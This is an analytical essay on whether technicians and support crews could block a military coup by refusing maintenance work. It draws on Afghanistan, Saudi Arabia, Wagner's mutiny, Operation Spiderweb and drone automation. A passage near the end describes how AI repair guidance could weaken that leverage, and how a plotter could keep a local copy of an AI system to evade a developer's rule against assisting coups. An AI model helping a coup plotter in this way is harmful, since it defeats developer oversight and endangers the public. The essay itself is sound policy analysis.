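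By July the Taliban had assassinated at least seven pilots. The killings reduced the number of people who could fly and no doubt frightened other pilots, but they cannot explain why fewer aircraft were fit to fly. Isolated bases ran out of ammunition partly because too few aircraft could reach them, so the lack of mechanics caused some of that shortage.

The contractors' departure grounded helicopters but did much less to decide the war. Low morale probably did most to bring down the government. Many soldiers had gone unpaid for months. The Taliban took most districts through negotiated surrenders, and a base whose commander had agreed to surrender did not need air support. The air force also still had working aircraft at the end. *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* describes how many pilots flew them to neighbouring countries.

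The withdrawal may also have lowered morale directly. A senior Afghan officer told SIGAR that the Americans' departure from Bagram was a clear signal that no more logistics, medical help or salaries would come from abroad. That fits Singh's argument that soldiers choose the side they expect to win. If everyone sees a support crew leave, its exit can persuade soldiers that the war is lost while most of the aircraft still fly.

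### The Saudi air force over Yemen

Saudi Arabia's contractors stayed through the air campaign that the kingdom began leading against the Houthi movement in Yemen in March 2015. The kingdom flew mostly American and British aircraft. *UK Personnel Supporting the Saudi Armed Forces* (Lewis and Templar, 2018) draws on two years of interviews with former officials, managers and technicians, and on previously unpublished British government papers.

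They found about 7,000 people supporting the Saudi forces under British arrangements. The arms company BAE Systems employed 6,200 of them, and about 500 worked on communications for the National Guard. Another 200 or so were British civil servants and military personnel. CAAT, which campaigns against the arms trade, gives a more recent figure of 6,800 for BAE. BAE's total includes Saudis, Australians and others, as well as trainers, buyers and managers, so these figures are not counts of British mechanics.

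Far fewer foreigners work beside the combat aircraft. Technicians told Lewis and Templar that each operational squadron of Tornados or Typhoons, the two British-supplied jets, had 5 to 15 foreign staff. Their jobs included loading weapons, supervising others who did so and running a flight line of 24 aircraft. A 2017 BAE job description covers the weapons systems of 81 Tornados. A former BAE manager said that Saudi airmen did the basic maintenance at the forward base for most of the Yemen missions, and that jets needing more extensive repairs flew back to their main bases, where foreigners helped with the work.

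British ministers played down Britain's role in supporting Saudi aircraft. One told Parliament in 2016 that there was no British involvement in arming aircraft for missions. According to UK Defence Journal, another confirmed that members of the Royal Air Force on loan to BAE had given routine engineering support to Saudi aircraft fighting in Yemen. Both statements could be accurate if the first minister used "British" to mean only government staff.

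In 1980, officials at the British defence ministry already doubted privately that the Saudi air force would ever "operate effectively" without many foreign contract staff. Under a 1973 agreement, Saudis were supposed to replace the foreigners, but seven years later the company that became BAE still had about 2,000 employees in the kingdom. Its workforce there has since more than tripled, although more of the staff are now Saudi.

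If foreigners are essential mainly for deep maintenance, however, Saudi crews could keep launching jets after a sudden departure until each one came due for a major service. Suppose a jet needs one after every 100 days of flying and the fleet is spread evenly through the cycle. About 1 per cent of the fleet would then drop out each day, much like the Black Hawks. Faults that only foreigners could diagnose would ground some jets sooner. The British could ground only the aircraft they supplied, the Tornados and Typhoons, which make up just under half of the Saudi combat fleet.

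### What happened when Britain held back

Britain promised in a secret 1986 agreement that its civilian and military personnel would remain available to arm and support Saudi aircraft during a war. The Foreign Office had objected that this could involve Britain in an unlawful conflict, but it lost the argument. The agreement lets Britain withdraw people who are in danger, or suspend its support altogether, after consulting the Saudis. Lewis and Templar found in 2018 that Britain had not suspended its support because of the war in Yemen.

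Britain has withheld smaller kinds of support. At the end of 2008, when it was giving up cluster bombs, it withdrew the staff who maintained and handled them for the Saudis. It had also offered to exchange the British-made ones for newer guided bombs, but the Saudis refused. In December 2016 both governments admitted that Saudi jets had dropped those cluster bombs in Yemen, so the weapons had remained usable for years without British handlers.

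A foreign armourer told Lewis and Templar that his BAE managers stopped him from loading bombs after Saudi Arabia began an earlier series of airstrikes in Yemen in November 2009. Saudis loaded them instead, while he stood behind them and whispered if he saw a danger. He and his colleagues kept repairing the jets at night. BAE had withdrawn its people from the most embarrassing job, which the Saudis could do themselves, and left them in the jobs that were harder to fill. A coup plotter whose contractors refused only to load weapons could get the loading done just as easily.

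Foreign technicians can also be more committed than their contracts require. During the 1991 Gulf War, while Iraqi missiles were falling on the air base at Dhahran, many BAE employees stayed even after an aircraft arrived to evacuate them.

The Afghan Special Mission Wing was meant for raids on terrorists and drug traffickers, but ministers and other powerful people kept diverting it to general transport. The Americans fined the Afghans for this, withholding $582,306 between August and November 2018. Transport trips still made up 48 per cent of the wing's sorties in early 2020 and 33 per cent that spring. The fine was less than 0.5 per cent of the $129 million that the Americans budgeted for the wing's maintenance contractors in 2020. The Americans could have grounded the wing by removing those contractors, but that would also have stopped the raids they wanted.

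### Technicians, firms and governments

A foreign mechanic usually has no relatives among the protesters and no long-standing loyalty to the general who gives the orders. He is therefore less likely than an Iranian homafar to join a revolution, and perhaps less likely to be drawn into a plot. In theory he can also go home, but several people who had worked in Saudi Arabia told Lewis and Templar that their employers had kept their passports, and most of them saw this as a way to control staff. One was told that Saudi law stopped requiring this in 2015.

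Workers who object have few places to complain. Saudi labour law does not protect whistleblowers, and a British tribunal has ruled that it has no jurisdiction over employees based mainly in the kingdom. Some departing BAE staff received up to £15,000 for signing agreements that forbade them to criticise the company. According to an answer on Parallel Parliament, the British defence ministry expects contractors who learn of possible war crimes to report them through their companies. The decision to stop work therefore tends to pass from the technician to a manager who has a contract to protect.

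The manager's actions depend largely on who pays. In 2020 the United States budgeted $705 million for contractors to maintain Afghan aircraft, which the Afghan government could hardly have paid itself. The contractors also needed American or allied troops to protect them, and could not work at Shindand air base because those troops did not control it. Once the United States withdrew its money and troops, the firms' willingness to stay made little difference.

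Saudi Arabia pays for its own support and guards its own bases. It also bought nearly half of Britain's arms exports between 2012 and 2016, so a British government that suspended support would hurt one of its own industries. BAE works under contract to the British defence ministry but answers to the Saudis day to day. A plotter who seized such a rich state would take over the contract along with the treasury. In a poor state that depends on foreign aid, he would also need the donor's consent.

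In Afghanistan the power to ground the air force had passed to Washington, which then agreed with the Taliban to withdraw the contractors who maintained the aircraft. President Ashraf Ghani seems not to have understood this dependence. An official close to him told SIGAR that when Ghani heard his forces were carrying out 95 per cent of their operations independently, he assumed they were also providing their own support. In Saudi Arabia several parties share the power to ground the air force. The British government can suspend the whole arrangement, BAE can withdraw its people from particular jobs, and Saudi crews can do enough of the work to make a partial refusal ineffective.

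Neither case shows that a foreign government would act within the few days of a coup. The Afghan withdrawal took more than a year from the agreement to the last flight, and BAE pulled its armourers back only after the bombing had started. A firm might act faster out of caution. If there were shooting in the capital, it would probably tell its staff to stay indoors, which would stop repairs for both sides and favour whichever had more aircraft ready. The plotter could not train replacements in time, though he would not need them if he won within days. The Special Mission Wing expected to need about six years to retrain its Mi-17 mechanics for the Black Hawk.

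Foreign contractors might not refuse to maintain a coup leader's aircraft. If their home government preferred him to the ruler he was overthrowing, it could leave the technicians at his bases and call home those who served his opponents.

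## Mercenaries and unknowing helpers: Wagner's mutiny and Operation Spiderweb

A foreign contractor answers to a firm and to the government behind it, so a plotter might hope for more obedience from mercenaries who follow a single patron, or from people who do not know what they are helping with. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a mercenary company funded by the Russian state, mutinied against the defence ministry. Two years later, Russian truck drivers carried Ukrainian drones to Russian air bases, believing they were delivering prefabricated houses.

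### A private army on the state's payroll

The businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin owned Wagner, but the group used the Russian army's heavy equipment and aircraft, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin acknowledges that Russian state fully funded Wagner Group "private military company"* (2023). After the mutiny, President Vladimir Putin said the state had fully funded the group. He put its pay and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023 at 86.3 billion roubles, or about $1 billion, according to Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget*. Prigozhin's company Concord earned another 80 billion roubles from catering contracts, The Moscow Times (2023) reported, so some of Prigozhin's own income also came from the state.

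Modern Diplomacy's *How Putin’s Coup-Proofing Measures Have Undermined Russia’s War Effort in Ukraine* (2023) puts Wagner's strength at about 50,000. Basic pay for the year came to 70.4 billion roubles, or about 117,000 roubles ($1,400) a month per person. This average is crude because Wagner's numbers changed a great deal during that year. But it suggests that a plotter could pay 20 mechanics with $28,000 a month, so his main problem would be knowing whom they would obey.

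Wagner relied on the defence ministry for ammunition, and Prigozhin complained for months that he was getting too little. A timeline in The Moscow Times (2023) records his claim that officials had cut off his special phone lines to stop him asking for more. In May he filmed himself among the bodies of his fighters and threatened to pull out of Bakhmut, the Ukrainian city they were attacking. He had an interest in blaming the ministry for his losses, so his complaints don't prove how short of ammunition he was. Fortune (2023) notes that the United States had accused North Korea of supplying Wagner with rockets and missiles, which would fit a real shortage, but Wagner and North Korea denied it.

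The quarrel then turned to who would control Wagner's people. On 11 June the ministry announced that all volunteer units had to sign contracts with it by 1 July. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Voluntary (but compulsory) contracts* (2023), the ministry said this would give the volunteers legal status and standardise their provisioning. The Chechen unit Akhmat signed first, and Prigozhin refused. International Crisis Group (2023) reports that Putin had signed the order and that Prigozhin was losing the fight. According to ABC News' *A year ago, Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged the Kremlin* (2024), the order seems to have been the final trigger for the mutiny.

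Prigozhin began his mutiny on 23 June, twelve days after the announcement and eight days before the deadline. The ministry's control of supplies gave it leverage over Wagner, but Prigozhin also knew from the deadline how long he would still have a force of his own. A government that threatens to cut off an armed group may push it into acting while it still has supplies. A plotter might likewise act early if he learned that someone else was about to take over the contract to service his robots.

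### Who resisted and who stood aside

Wagner's fighters crossed from Ukraine into Russia and seized the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, a city of 1.1 million people. Columns then drove north, and *Prigozhin's Mutiny by the Hour* (Pir-Budagyan, 2023) reports that some of the men reached Kolomna, about 120 kilometres from Moscow, on 24 June. That evening Prigozhin called off the march after negotiating with President Alyaksandr Lukashenko of Belarus.

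Very few people tried to stop them. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Anatomy of Prigozhin's Mutiny and the Future of Russia's Mercenary Industry*, local authorities and the security services stayed almost entirely uninvolved. The main resistance came from the air, and Wagner destroyed several aircraft and killed between 10 and 20 pilots. Komin (2023) writes that Prigozhin was counting on solidarity from senior army officers and may not have been completely mistaken. If so, the officers who sympathised still didn't march with him. Officers may have stayed in barracks because they sympathised or because, as Singh would expect, they were waiting to see who won. Putin later thanked soldiers for "stopping civil war", though few of them had fought.

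Wagner's dependence on the state did not slow its march. The fighters already had their vehicles and weapons, and the mutiny lasted about a day. If the ministry had stopped every delivery on the morning of 24 June, the cutoff would hardly have affected Wagner before the deal that evening. Shortages would have begun to matter if Prigozhin had tried to hold Rostov for weeks.

The mutiny was also not quite a coup, because Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leadership and did not claim the presidency. International Crisis Group thinks he may have hoped to win Putin's support against the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the top general, Valery Gerasimov. Some officers who stood aside might have resisted an open attempt to replace Putin.

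The state then began recovering Wagner's people. According to the risk consultancy AKE Group (2023), Putin gave the mutineers three options, including joining the Russian military and going to Belarus. An analyst for USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, said the defence ministry and outside bodies with Kremlin connections were dividing up the company. Prigozhin died in August. The state had got rid of the patron but kept at least some of his workforce, which it needed for the war.

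A government that defeated a coup might be similarly lenient with the plotter's mechanics, since it would want its aircraft and robots working soon afterward. If mechanics expect this leniency, they risk less whether they serve the plotter or leave him.

### Whether parallel forces make rulers safer

Many rulers keep armed units outside the army's command to make a coup harder, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, Erica De Bruin finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have presidential guards, militarised police or similar forces (summarised in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*).

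Like Singh's theory, the explanation treats a coup as a coordination game. A parallel force adds people who, in the words of a 2017 paper quoted in Modern Diplomacy, "lack the incentive to move in concert with the others". The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* opens with the opposite case, in which plotters who can coordinate thoroughly in advance may not have to move any troops, because they can simply announce that they have taken power. A support crew could not stop such plotters, as there would be no machines to ground, but a separate guard makes that kind of coup harder.

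Counterbalancing also carries risks. De Bruin argues that the army's resentment of its rivals can provoke new coup attempts, and that an attempt against a counterbalanced ruler is more likely to grow into a civil war. So a parallel force makes a ruler safer once a coup has begun, but it may also lead to more attempts. Wagner's mutiny shows a further danger, because the parallel force itself rebelled and the army let it pass. But one mutiny can't overturn a finding about averages, and a presidential guard, unlike Wagner, normally has no private owner.

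A ruler who keeps a parallel force to protect himself from the army also has to decide who supplies it. If the force draws its ammunition from army depots, the army can cut off its supply, as Prigozhin said it was doing to Wagner. If the force has its own depots and mechanics, it can protect the ruler better against the army, but it is also more dangerous to him. He would face the same choice with robots. If the guard's robots and the army's robots go to one base for repairs, the technicians there could put both out of action, and so could any plotter who controlled the base.

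Hiring through a patron also makes a refusal more sudden. Mass refusal is very unlikely among a hundred mechanics who decide independently. But if they all follow one patron who has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the plotter has the same chance of losing them all at once.

A higher payment might not win such a patron back. In a piece published by Russia Matters, a researcher who has talked to mutineers says those from combat-related revolts were often the most passionate, even years later, and sometimes showed their scars to justify what they had done. Prigozhin, too, complained that his men had received little recognition for their fighting. The state had paid them a billion dollars in a year and still lost control of them for a day.

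### An attack with 117 drones

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, in an attack it called Operation Spiderweb. The SBU says in *June 1, 2025* that 117 FPV drones struck four airfields after more than a year and a half of preparation. CUAS Hub reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own operator, which makes 117 operators. These figures all come from Ukraine, but the independent accounts don't contradict them.

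The damage is more disputed. The SBU claims it destroyed 41 aircraft and caused losses of over $7 billion. Two American officials estimated that around ten were destroyed and up to 20 hit, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counts 11 bombers and a cargo aircraft as probably destroyed, all at two of the four bases. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed aircraft and that drone footage showed up to 23.

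Part of the gap comes from the difference between hitting an aircraft and destroying it. RBC-Ukraine's *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the SBU's estimate that 41 aircraft were hit and more than ten of those destroyed. The number destroyed is close to Liang's total. Russian investigators valued the damage at only 2 billion roubles ($23.7 million), which is about a three-hundredth of the Ukrainian figure and surely less than twelve large aircraft are worth.

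By Liang's count, Ukraine used about ten drones for every aircraft it destroyed. The attack was still a considerable success, and it needed no repair crew because each drone flew only once.

### What the helpers knew

SBU head Vasyl Malyuk said each operative was responsible for one sector of the work and did not know about the others, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025). RBC-Ukraine adds that most participants were unaware of the operation's full scale or objective. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, another summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation, says the pilots trained for months but learned their targets only at the last minute.

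Each Ukrainian pilot knew that he was flying armed drones for his own country in a war, although he did not know which airfield he would attack. The drivers did not know that they were taking part in an attack at all. Only five drivers are known to have been deceived in this way, compared with 117 pilots who flew willingly. Spiderweb is therefore weak evidence that deceit can replace willing people, because the planners used deceit to get the drones transported and relied on willing pilots to carry out the attack.

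According to Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025), the five were civilians who thought they had taken a routine job. The Insider's *Court frees drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb attacks* (2026) reports that some worked for a business registered to Artem Tymofeyev, the Ukrainian who organised the transport from inside Russia, and others knew him only as a customer. One driver, Vasily Pytikov, died when his truck exploded in the Amur region. The Russian authorities arrested the other four and accused them of terrorism.

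Zelensky said soon after the attack that the drivers didn't know, but he had good reason to protect them even if they did. The better evidence comes from Russia. In September 2026 prosecutors refused to approve the indictment because there was too little evidence of the drivers' involvement, and a Moscow court released them after a year and four months in detention. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) reports that the case remains open and that the four aren't yet allowed to go home to the Urals. A lack of evidence doesn't prove ignorance, but Russian prosecutors are very unlikely to have wanted to look lenient in this case.

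Keeping the drivers ignorant made them unreliable. Malyuk said the SBU had meant to attack before 9 May but lost about a month because drivers went drinking over Easter and the May holidays and his people could not reach them. The drivers thought they were delivering houses, so they had no reason to hurry, and the SBU could not tell them why the date mattered.

The secret also nearly came out when one of the five drivers noticed that a roof had shifted and found drones underneath. He phoned his employer, Tymofeyev, and accepted his innocent explanation. One discovery among five drivers is a high rate, and the operation survived because the driver called Tymofeyev instead of the police.

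### Repair work after a public seizure of power

Suppose each helper has a 1 per cent chance per day of discovering what he is really working on. The chance that five drivers all remain ignorant through a four-day journey is then 82 per cent (0.99^20). For twenty mechanics, it is 55 per cent over three days, 24 per cent over a week and 0.2 per cent over a month. The 1 per cent rate is probably too low. If one driver discovered the truth during the journey, that would be one discovery in 20 days of combined work, or 5 per cent a day. At that rate, the chance that all the mechanics remain ignorant for three days would be about 5 per cent.

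This arithmetic applies only while the plot is secret. Once a plotter has seized the capital, the mechanics can learn about the coup from television. The table shows roughly what he could still hide from each group.

| Work | While the plot is secret | After a public seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Driving supplies | Looks like ordinary freight | Drivers pass the checkpoints and see whose they are |
| Charging batteries | Looks like routine service | The crew recognises its own machines in the streets |
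| Rearming | Can look like preparation for an exercise | Empty magazines show that the machines have fired |
| Repair | Looks like normal wear | Bullet holes and fault reports show what happened |
| Making parts in a distant factory | Looks normal | May still look normal for weeks |

Hiding the purpose of repair work from technicians is especially hard, because they need information to do it. Spiderweb's drivers needed only an address, whereas Ukrainian technicians rely on pilots' reports of how a drone failed. If a coup plotter withheld such reports, repairs would be slower and worse, but supplying them would tell the crew what its machines were doing. If the robots needed service every two days, as the robot at the crossroads did, the plotter would have to choose within 48 hours.

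He would also have trouble fooling the same kind of worker twice. The day after Spiderweb, Russian police began inspecting trucks across the country, and Militarnyi's *Truck Drivers Share Their Role in Operation Spider’s Web* mentions traffic jams several kilometres long in the Irkutsk region.

Compartmentalization would still help a plotter before the coup, probably more than it helped the SBU. The SBU spent a year and a half making work in a hostile country look ordinary. A general wouldn't need to disguise an order to his own technicians to charge and arm his robots, because that is their normal work.

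Once the coup had begun, the plotter could no longer hide it from the crew and would have to justify it to them. Prigozhin marched openly and called it a "march for justice". A plotter could likewise tell his mechanics that he was saving the constitution from somebody else, and those who had heard no other account might believe him. Some would also have a selfish reason to believe him. A mechanic who has unknowingly armed a coup may fear prison if it fails, especially if he knows that the four Spiderweb drivers spent a year and four months in detention.

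Others would turn on the plotter as soon as they understood the plot. The surviving drivers say that when the drones came out of their trucks, they called the police and tried to shoot the drones down. They said this while defending themselves against terrorism charges, so they may have embellished it. Once the drones were in the air, the drivers could do very little. But a repair crew that changed its mind on the second day of a coup would have many of the robots in its workshop, with their batteries out.

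## Machines that take over support work

If machines did the repairs, a coup plotter would not have to worry about his repair crew changing its mind. Machines already launch and charge police drones in American cities and carry supplies to Ukrainian trenches, but people still fit explosives and do nearly all the repairs.

| Task | Automated in regular use | Demonstrated or claimed | Still manual |
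|---|---|---|---|
| Charging and battery exchange | Docks charge police drones | Docks that swap batteries | Most charging near the front |
| Launch and recovery | Police drones take off from docks and return to them | Launch from ground robots | Carrying combat drones to the launch point |
| Transport | Remotely driven robots carry supplies | Long drives without an operator | Loading, and securing broken robots |
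| Rearming | Little for small drones | Little for small drones | Fitting and arming charges |
| Fault diagnosis | Docks report common faults | AI advice on unusual ones | Tracing faults on the spot |
| Repair | 3D printers make some parts | Robots that fit them | Opening the machine and fixing it |
| Software upkeep | AI writes code at AI companies | AI-written radio updates | Testing against real jammers |

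### Docks that charge and launch drones

A dock is a weatherproof box, often on a roof, where a drone takes off, lands and recharges. American police send docked drones to look at an incident before officers arrive. Dallas has eight docks on fire stations, and its drones have gone to more than 2,000 incidents since 20 May 2026, according to Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program*. A police pilot decides when to launch and flies the drone up to two miles from its dock, so one dock covers about 12.6 square miles, which is more than enough for a government district.

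Drone docks still need some human visits. The American maker Skydio states in its 2026 maintenance manual that its dock lasts five years if the owner maintains it. Once a year, the company's authorised technicians have to replace the air filter, tighten the hinges and test the system. The owner has to install software updates and replace each battery after 300 cycles and the propellers after 250 flying hours. DJI (2024) lists a maximum maintenance interval of six months for its Dock 2.

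These intervals are long compared with a coup. A plotter could watch one building around the clock with three docked drones taking turns, each making 16 half-hour flights a day. This assumes that charging takes 45 minutes, the figure in Mail.ru's article on Russian docks, *Без праздников и выходных*. At Skydio's intervals, the drones would need new batteries after about 19 days and new propellers after 31, so if nothing broke, they could keep watch through a three-day coup without anyone touching them. A crew flying a Mavic by hand has to change a battery every 35 minutes.

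Something might break, though. Lawrence (2026) reports in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* that, according to Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, the share of flights that cannot land back in the dock has fallen from one in 100 to one in 1,000. The three drones would make 144 flights in three days. The chance that every flight would end in a dock is 24 per cent at the old rate and 87 per cent at the new one. Bry sells docks, so a buyer would want to check his figure, but if one drone failed, the other two would still be flying.

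Skydio also requires an inspection before every operational use, but a pilot can probably do much of it on a screen, and a coup plotter in a hurry could skip it.

The same article on Russian docks describes one that its maker says swaps batteries automatically, so a drone could leave again without waiting to recharge. The American police docks, by contrast, are in daily use. Neither kind loads explosives onto a drone, and a dock near the front would be an easy target because it stays in one place.

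A docked fleet also depends on electricity and a control room. San Francisco's police once lost power in their control room for about 20 minutes when a coffee maker tripped a circuit breaker while two drones were supporting officers at a shooting (Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*). A technician who wanted to stop a plotter's drones might do more by cutting the power at the fuse box than by refusing to charge batteries. The manufacturer Skydio may also be able to stop a customer's drones from flying by closing the customer's account, since customers check the condition of their drones and docks through its cloud service.

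Drone docks have not eliminated the need for pilots. San Francisco has 103 drones and about 70 qualified pilots, though many of the drones are small ones that officers launch by hand. Cincinnati moved officers from patrol to flying when it was about 140 officers short of its authorised strength. At a session that Skydio sponsored, a Cincinnati police official said that 21 per cent of the time, patrol officers no longer had to attend (Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*). The drones may have saved labour there overall, but the department first had to find people to fly them.

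### Several drones for each pilot

Ukrainian units have begun to assign several drones to one pilot. A heavy bomber drone often flies more than 25 minutes each way, and each one used to need its own pilot for the whole trip. Lasar's Group, a bomber unit, now uses route-planning software to let one pilot handle up to five bombers. The pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike (Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*).

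This saves a great deal of pilots' time but doesn't reduce the work on the ground. Suppose each bomber flies for 50 minutes and spends five more on its attack. Five bombers with a pilot each take 275 minutes of pilots' time, while one pilot who handles only the attacks needs 25. If fitting batteries and bombs takes 25 minutes of labour per aircraft, the ground crew works 125 minutes in both cases, and its share of the total labour rises from 31 to 83 per cent. Automating the Reaper would also raise the ground crew's share. With either aircraft, a plotter would have to persuade fewer pilots but the same number of loaders.

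Supply drones can also work in groups. Ukraine's defence ministry says the Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled the cargo it delivered in its first month of using group control (Texty's *Ціла група дронів одночасно* (2026)). The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones leave one after another and navigate without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only at the end. The ministry wants to expand the system, and the battalion may also have received more drones that month, so the software may not account for the whole increase. If each drone carried the same load as before, the crew had to load twice as many flights.

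Cheap drones still usually have one pilot each, according to a commentary for RUSI. Russia also claims to be moving away from this arrangement. An industry source told the state news agency TASS that Russian operators had tested switching between several FPV drones in combat, and that AI would shorten operators' training by one to two months (Institute for the Study of War).

Autonomy could reduce work on the ground by making each drone more likely to hit. Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, argues that one automated FPV drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. It says a drone that finds and destroys its own target costs $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night FPV. If each drone takes a technician 30 minutes to prepare, using one instead of ten would save four and a half hours. If the company is right, a better computer on the drone would save more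 support labour than a machine that charged batteries. But the company sells autonomy, and its claim is about hard missions.

### Loading and arming

Claims about automation often leave out the work done before takeoff. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a system that automates 95 per cent of "the full interception cycle", from launch to the destruction of a Shahed drone. The operator picks a target and gives the command, and the interceptor finds, follows and hits it. The ministry says the system has worked in combat in the Kharkiv region.

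Much of the labour comes before that cycle starts. Euromaidan Press watched a training session for an interceptor team made up of a pilot, a navigator and a sapper. The sapper ties down the wires, tightens four propellers, straps on the battery and mounts the charge. He and his trainer then carry the drone to a launch point and wait for the order to arm it. If this preparation takes 30 person-minutes and the pilot and navigator then fly for ten minutes, one interception takes 50 person-minutes. Automating 95 per cent of the flight would save 19 person-minutes, or 38 per cent of the total.

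Automating drone launches can add work. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and requires more people. People still have to load the drones, in addition to maintaining the robots and launchers.

The person who arms the drones would be well placed to stop an attack, because he handles each one just before it leaves. But he would probably not be hard to replace in a team like this one, since its members were learning all three jobs.

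### Robots that recover robots

The LOKO is a Ukrainian four-wheeled robot that can tow broken machines back for repair. It weighs 1,450 kilograms, can tow vehicles of 1,000 to 1,500 kilograms, and can carry more than 500 kilograms, including smaller wrecks, on its platform (UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have added the LOKO heavy ground robot*). Its maker, NUMO Robotics, claims an off-road range of up to 60 kilometres and five hours of continuous operation. The LOKO has been through combat trials and the defence ministry has approved it, but there is little evidence yet of how often it recovers broken machines.

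Ukraine's 91st Separate Anti-Tank Battalion has described using a larger robot to recover a damaged one. An operator controlled the larger robot remotely, but a soldier went with it into the danger zone to secure the damaged robot and load it up the ramps. Jammers and interceptor drones protected him (UA.News' *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV*). The larger robot did the heavy pulling but could not attach the damaged one by itself. Zinkevych, the commander of the machine-gun robots, refuses to risk a soldier in this way.

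Ukraine's defence ministry wants robots to carry all front-line supplies and planned to contract for 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, according to UNIAN's *В Україні вперше впроваджують наземну станцію для оптоволоконних дронів*. Even if it meets that goal, people will still drive most of the robots remotely. DevDroid's robots drive themselves only for short stretches without a radio link, and then the operator takes over again. A company representative pointed out that Tesla needed ten years to make its autopilot work on roads, while front-line tracks have craters and no markings. Robots supporting a coup in a capital would have marked roads, which should be easier to navigate.

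### Finding a fault and fixing it

Software can already find many faults in a docked drone. Skydio's system marks each machine as working normally, limited or unable to fly, lists its faults with suggested remedies, and tells the owner when parts such as propellers are due for replacement. The company can send parts automatically when they are due or when something fails, but its service still includes technicians who diagnose and repair faults on site (Skydio's *Dock for X10 premium maintenance and repair service*).

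This works best for faults that the designers expected, such as worn propellers, and less well for those that appear only under jamming.

Both armies in Ukraine still rely on people for repairs. Russian field workshops assemble, repair and modify drones around the clock, and use 3D printers to make parts and munitions (Korneev (2026), in *Техника из печати*). A printer replaces a delivery from a factory, but a soldier still has to work out which part has failed, remove it and fit the new one. Ukraine's defence ministry has approved Nebokray, a mobile drone repair workshop, which suggests the ministry expects to need repairers for some time.

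Repair is harder to automate than charging because damage varies. A dock always receives the same model of drone in nearly the same position. A repair robot in a Ukrainian workshop might have to fix a bent frame and a melted connector on one machine, then clear wire from a wheel on another make. Ukraine's ground robots alone come in about 550 models.

Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a repair has 20 steps and a robot completes each correctly 95 per cent of the time, it finishes the repair without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. A robot that can notice and correct its mistakes would do better, but a demonstration in which a robot tightens one propeller still proves little about whether it can repair a drone. A plotter would need a person nearby to fix the failed repairs.

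### Guidance for people who cannot repair drones

AI could weaken technicians' leverage well before robots can replace them, because it could let other people do their jobs. Repairs take both knowledge and manual work, and the manual work is easy to hand to someone else. A robot would have to provide both, whereas an AI assistant needs only the knowledge if a soldier is willing to follow its instructions.

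Skydio's fault reports are a simple version of this, since they let the owner's staff change a propeller without working out what is wrong. An assistant that used a phone's camera might help with less predictable faults. It would share the main weakness of the video calls to Afghan mechanics, because it could not check by touch for a loose bearing. But it could advise a thousand soldiers at once, in their own language, so people who had never trained as mechanics could help with repairs.

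An example with invented numbers shows how much difference good guidance could make. In this example, ten technicians prepare 240 drones in a 12-hour day, at 30 minutes each, and then go on strike. An untrained soldier takes four hours per drone and ruins half of them, so he produces 1.5 a day, and the plotter needs 160 soldiers to replace the technicians. With good guidance, the soldier takes one hour per drone and ruins one in ten, so he produces 10.8 a day, and the plotter needs 23 soldiers. The strike then loses most of its effect, even though no robots have replaced the technicians.

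AI guidance would help least with explosives, where a misunderstanding can kill the soldier, and with faults that nobody has recorded. If the AI's developer could shut it off, the developer might also gain the power to block a coup. Forethought recommends that developers forbid AI systems to assist with coups. Such a rule would be hard to apply to repairs, because a question about a faulty motor looks the same on the day of a coup as it did the week before. A plotter could also keep a copy of the software on his own computers, where the developer might not be able to shut it off.

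Technicians could protect their position by keeping what they know out of manuals, but their army loses technicians in war, so it has good reason to want that knowledge written down.

### Writing code for a jammed radio

Anthropic and Google both publish figures for how much of their code AI writes. Even a very high share would not mean that AI could keep drones flying under jamming. A company's programmers can run new code on their own computers at once, but a drone unit first has to find out what the enemy is transmitting and then test its fix where the jammers are.

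Suppose a unit takes one day to record the jamming, one to write new software, one to test it and one to load it onto the drones. If AI cuts the writing to an hour, the whole job still takes just over three days. AI might also speed up analyzing the recordings, but not fitting new antennas. Skydio leaves its customers to install updates, even for docks that otherwise run largely by themselves.

AI-written code matters more because it could take away an individual engineer's power to block a coup. A plotter who needs five engineers with different skills faces a serious obstacle, because any one of them can refuse. But if AI let any one of them do the others' work, all five would have to refuse in order to stop him. The engineer who helped him would still have to understand radios well enough to notice when the AI's code was wrong.

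### Fifty people for a thousand robots

The robot at the Ukrainian crossroads needed up to four hours of work from a crew of perhaps three people every two days, or up to about six person-hours a day. At that rate, 1,000 such robots would need 6,000 person-hours a day, the work of 500 people on 12-hour days. If automation removed 90 per cent of those hours, the remaining work would take 50 people.

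The power the 50 have depends on whether automation makes the visits shorter or less frequent. The table assumes that each crew member's robots are due for service at different times and that nobody else can do the work.

| | No automation | Visits a tenth as long | Visits a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Time between visits | 2 days | 2 days | 20 days |
| Robots each person looks after | 2 | 20 | 20 |
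| Robots stopped after three days if everyone refuses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 150 |
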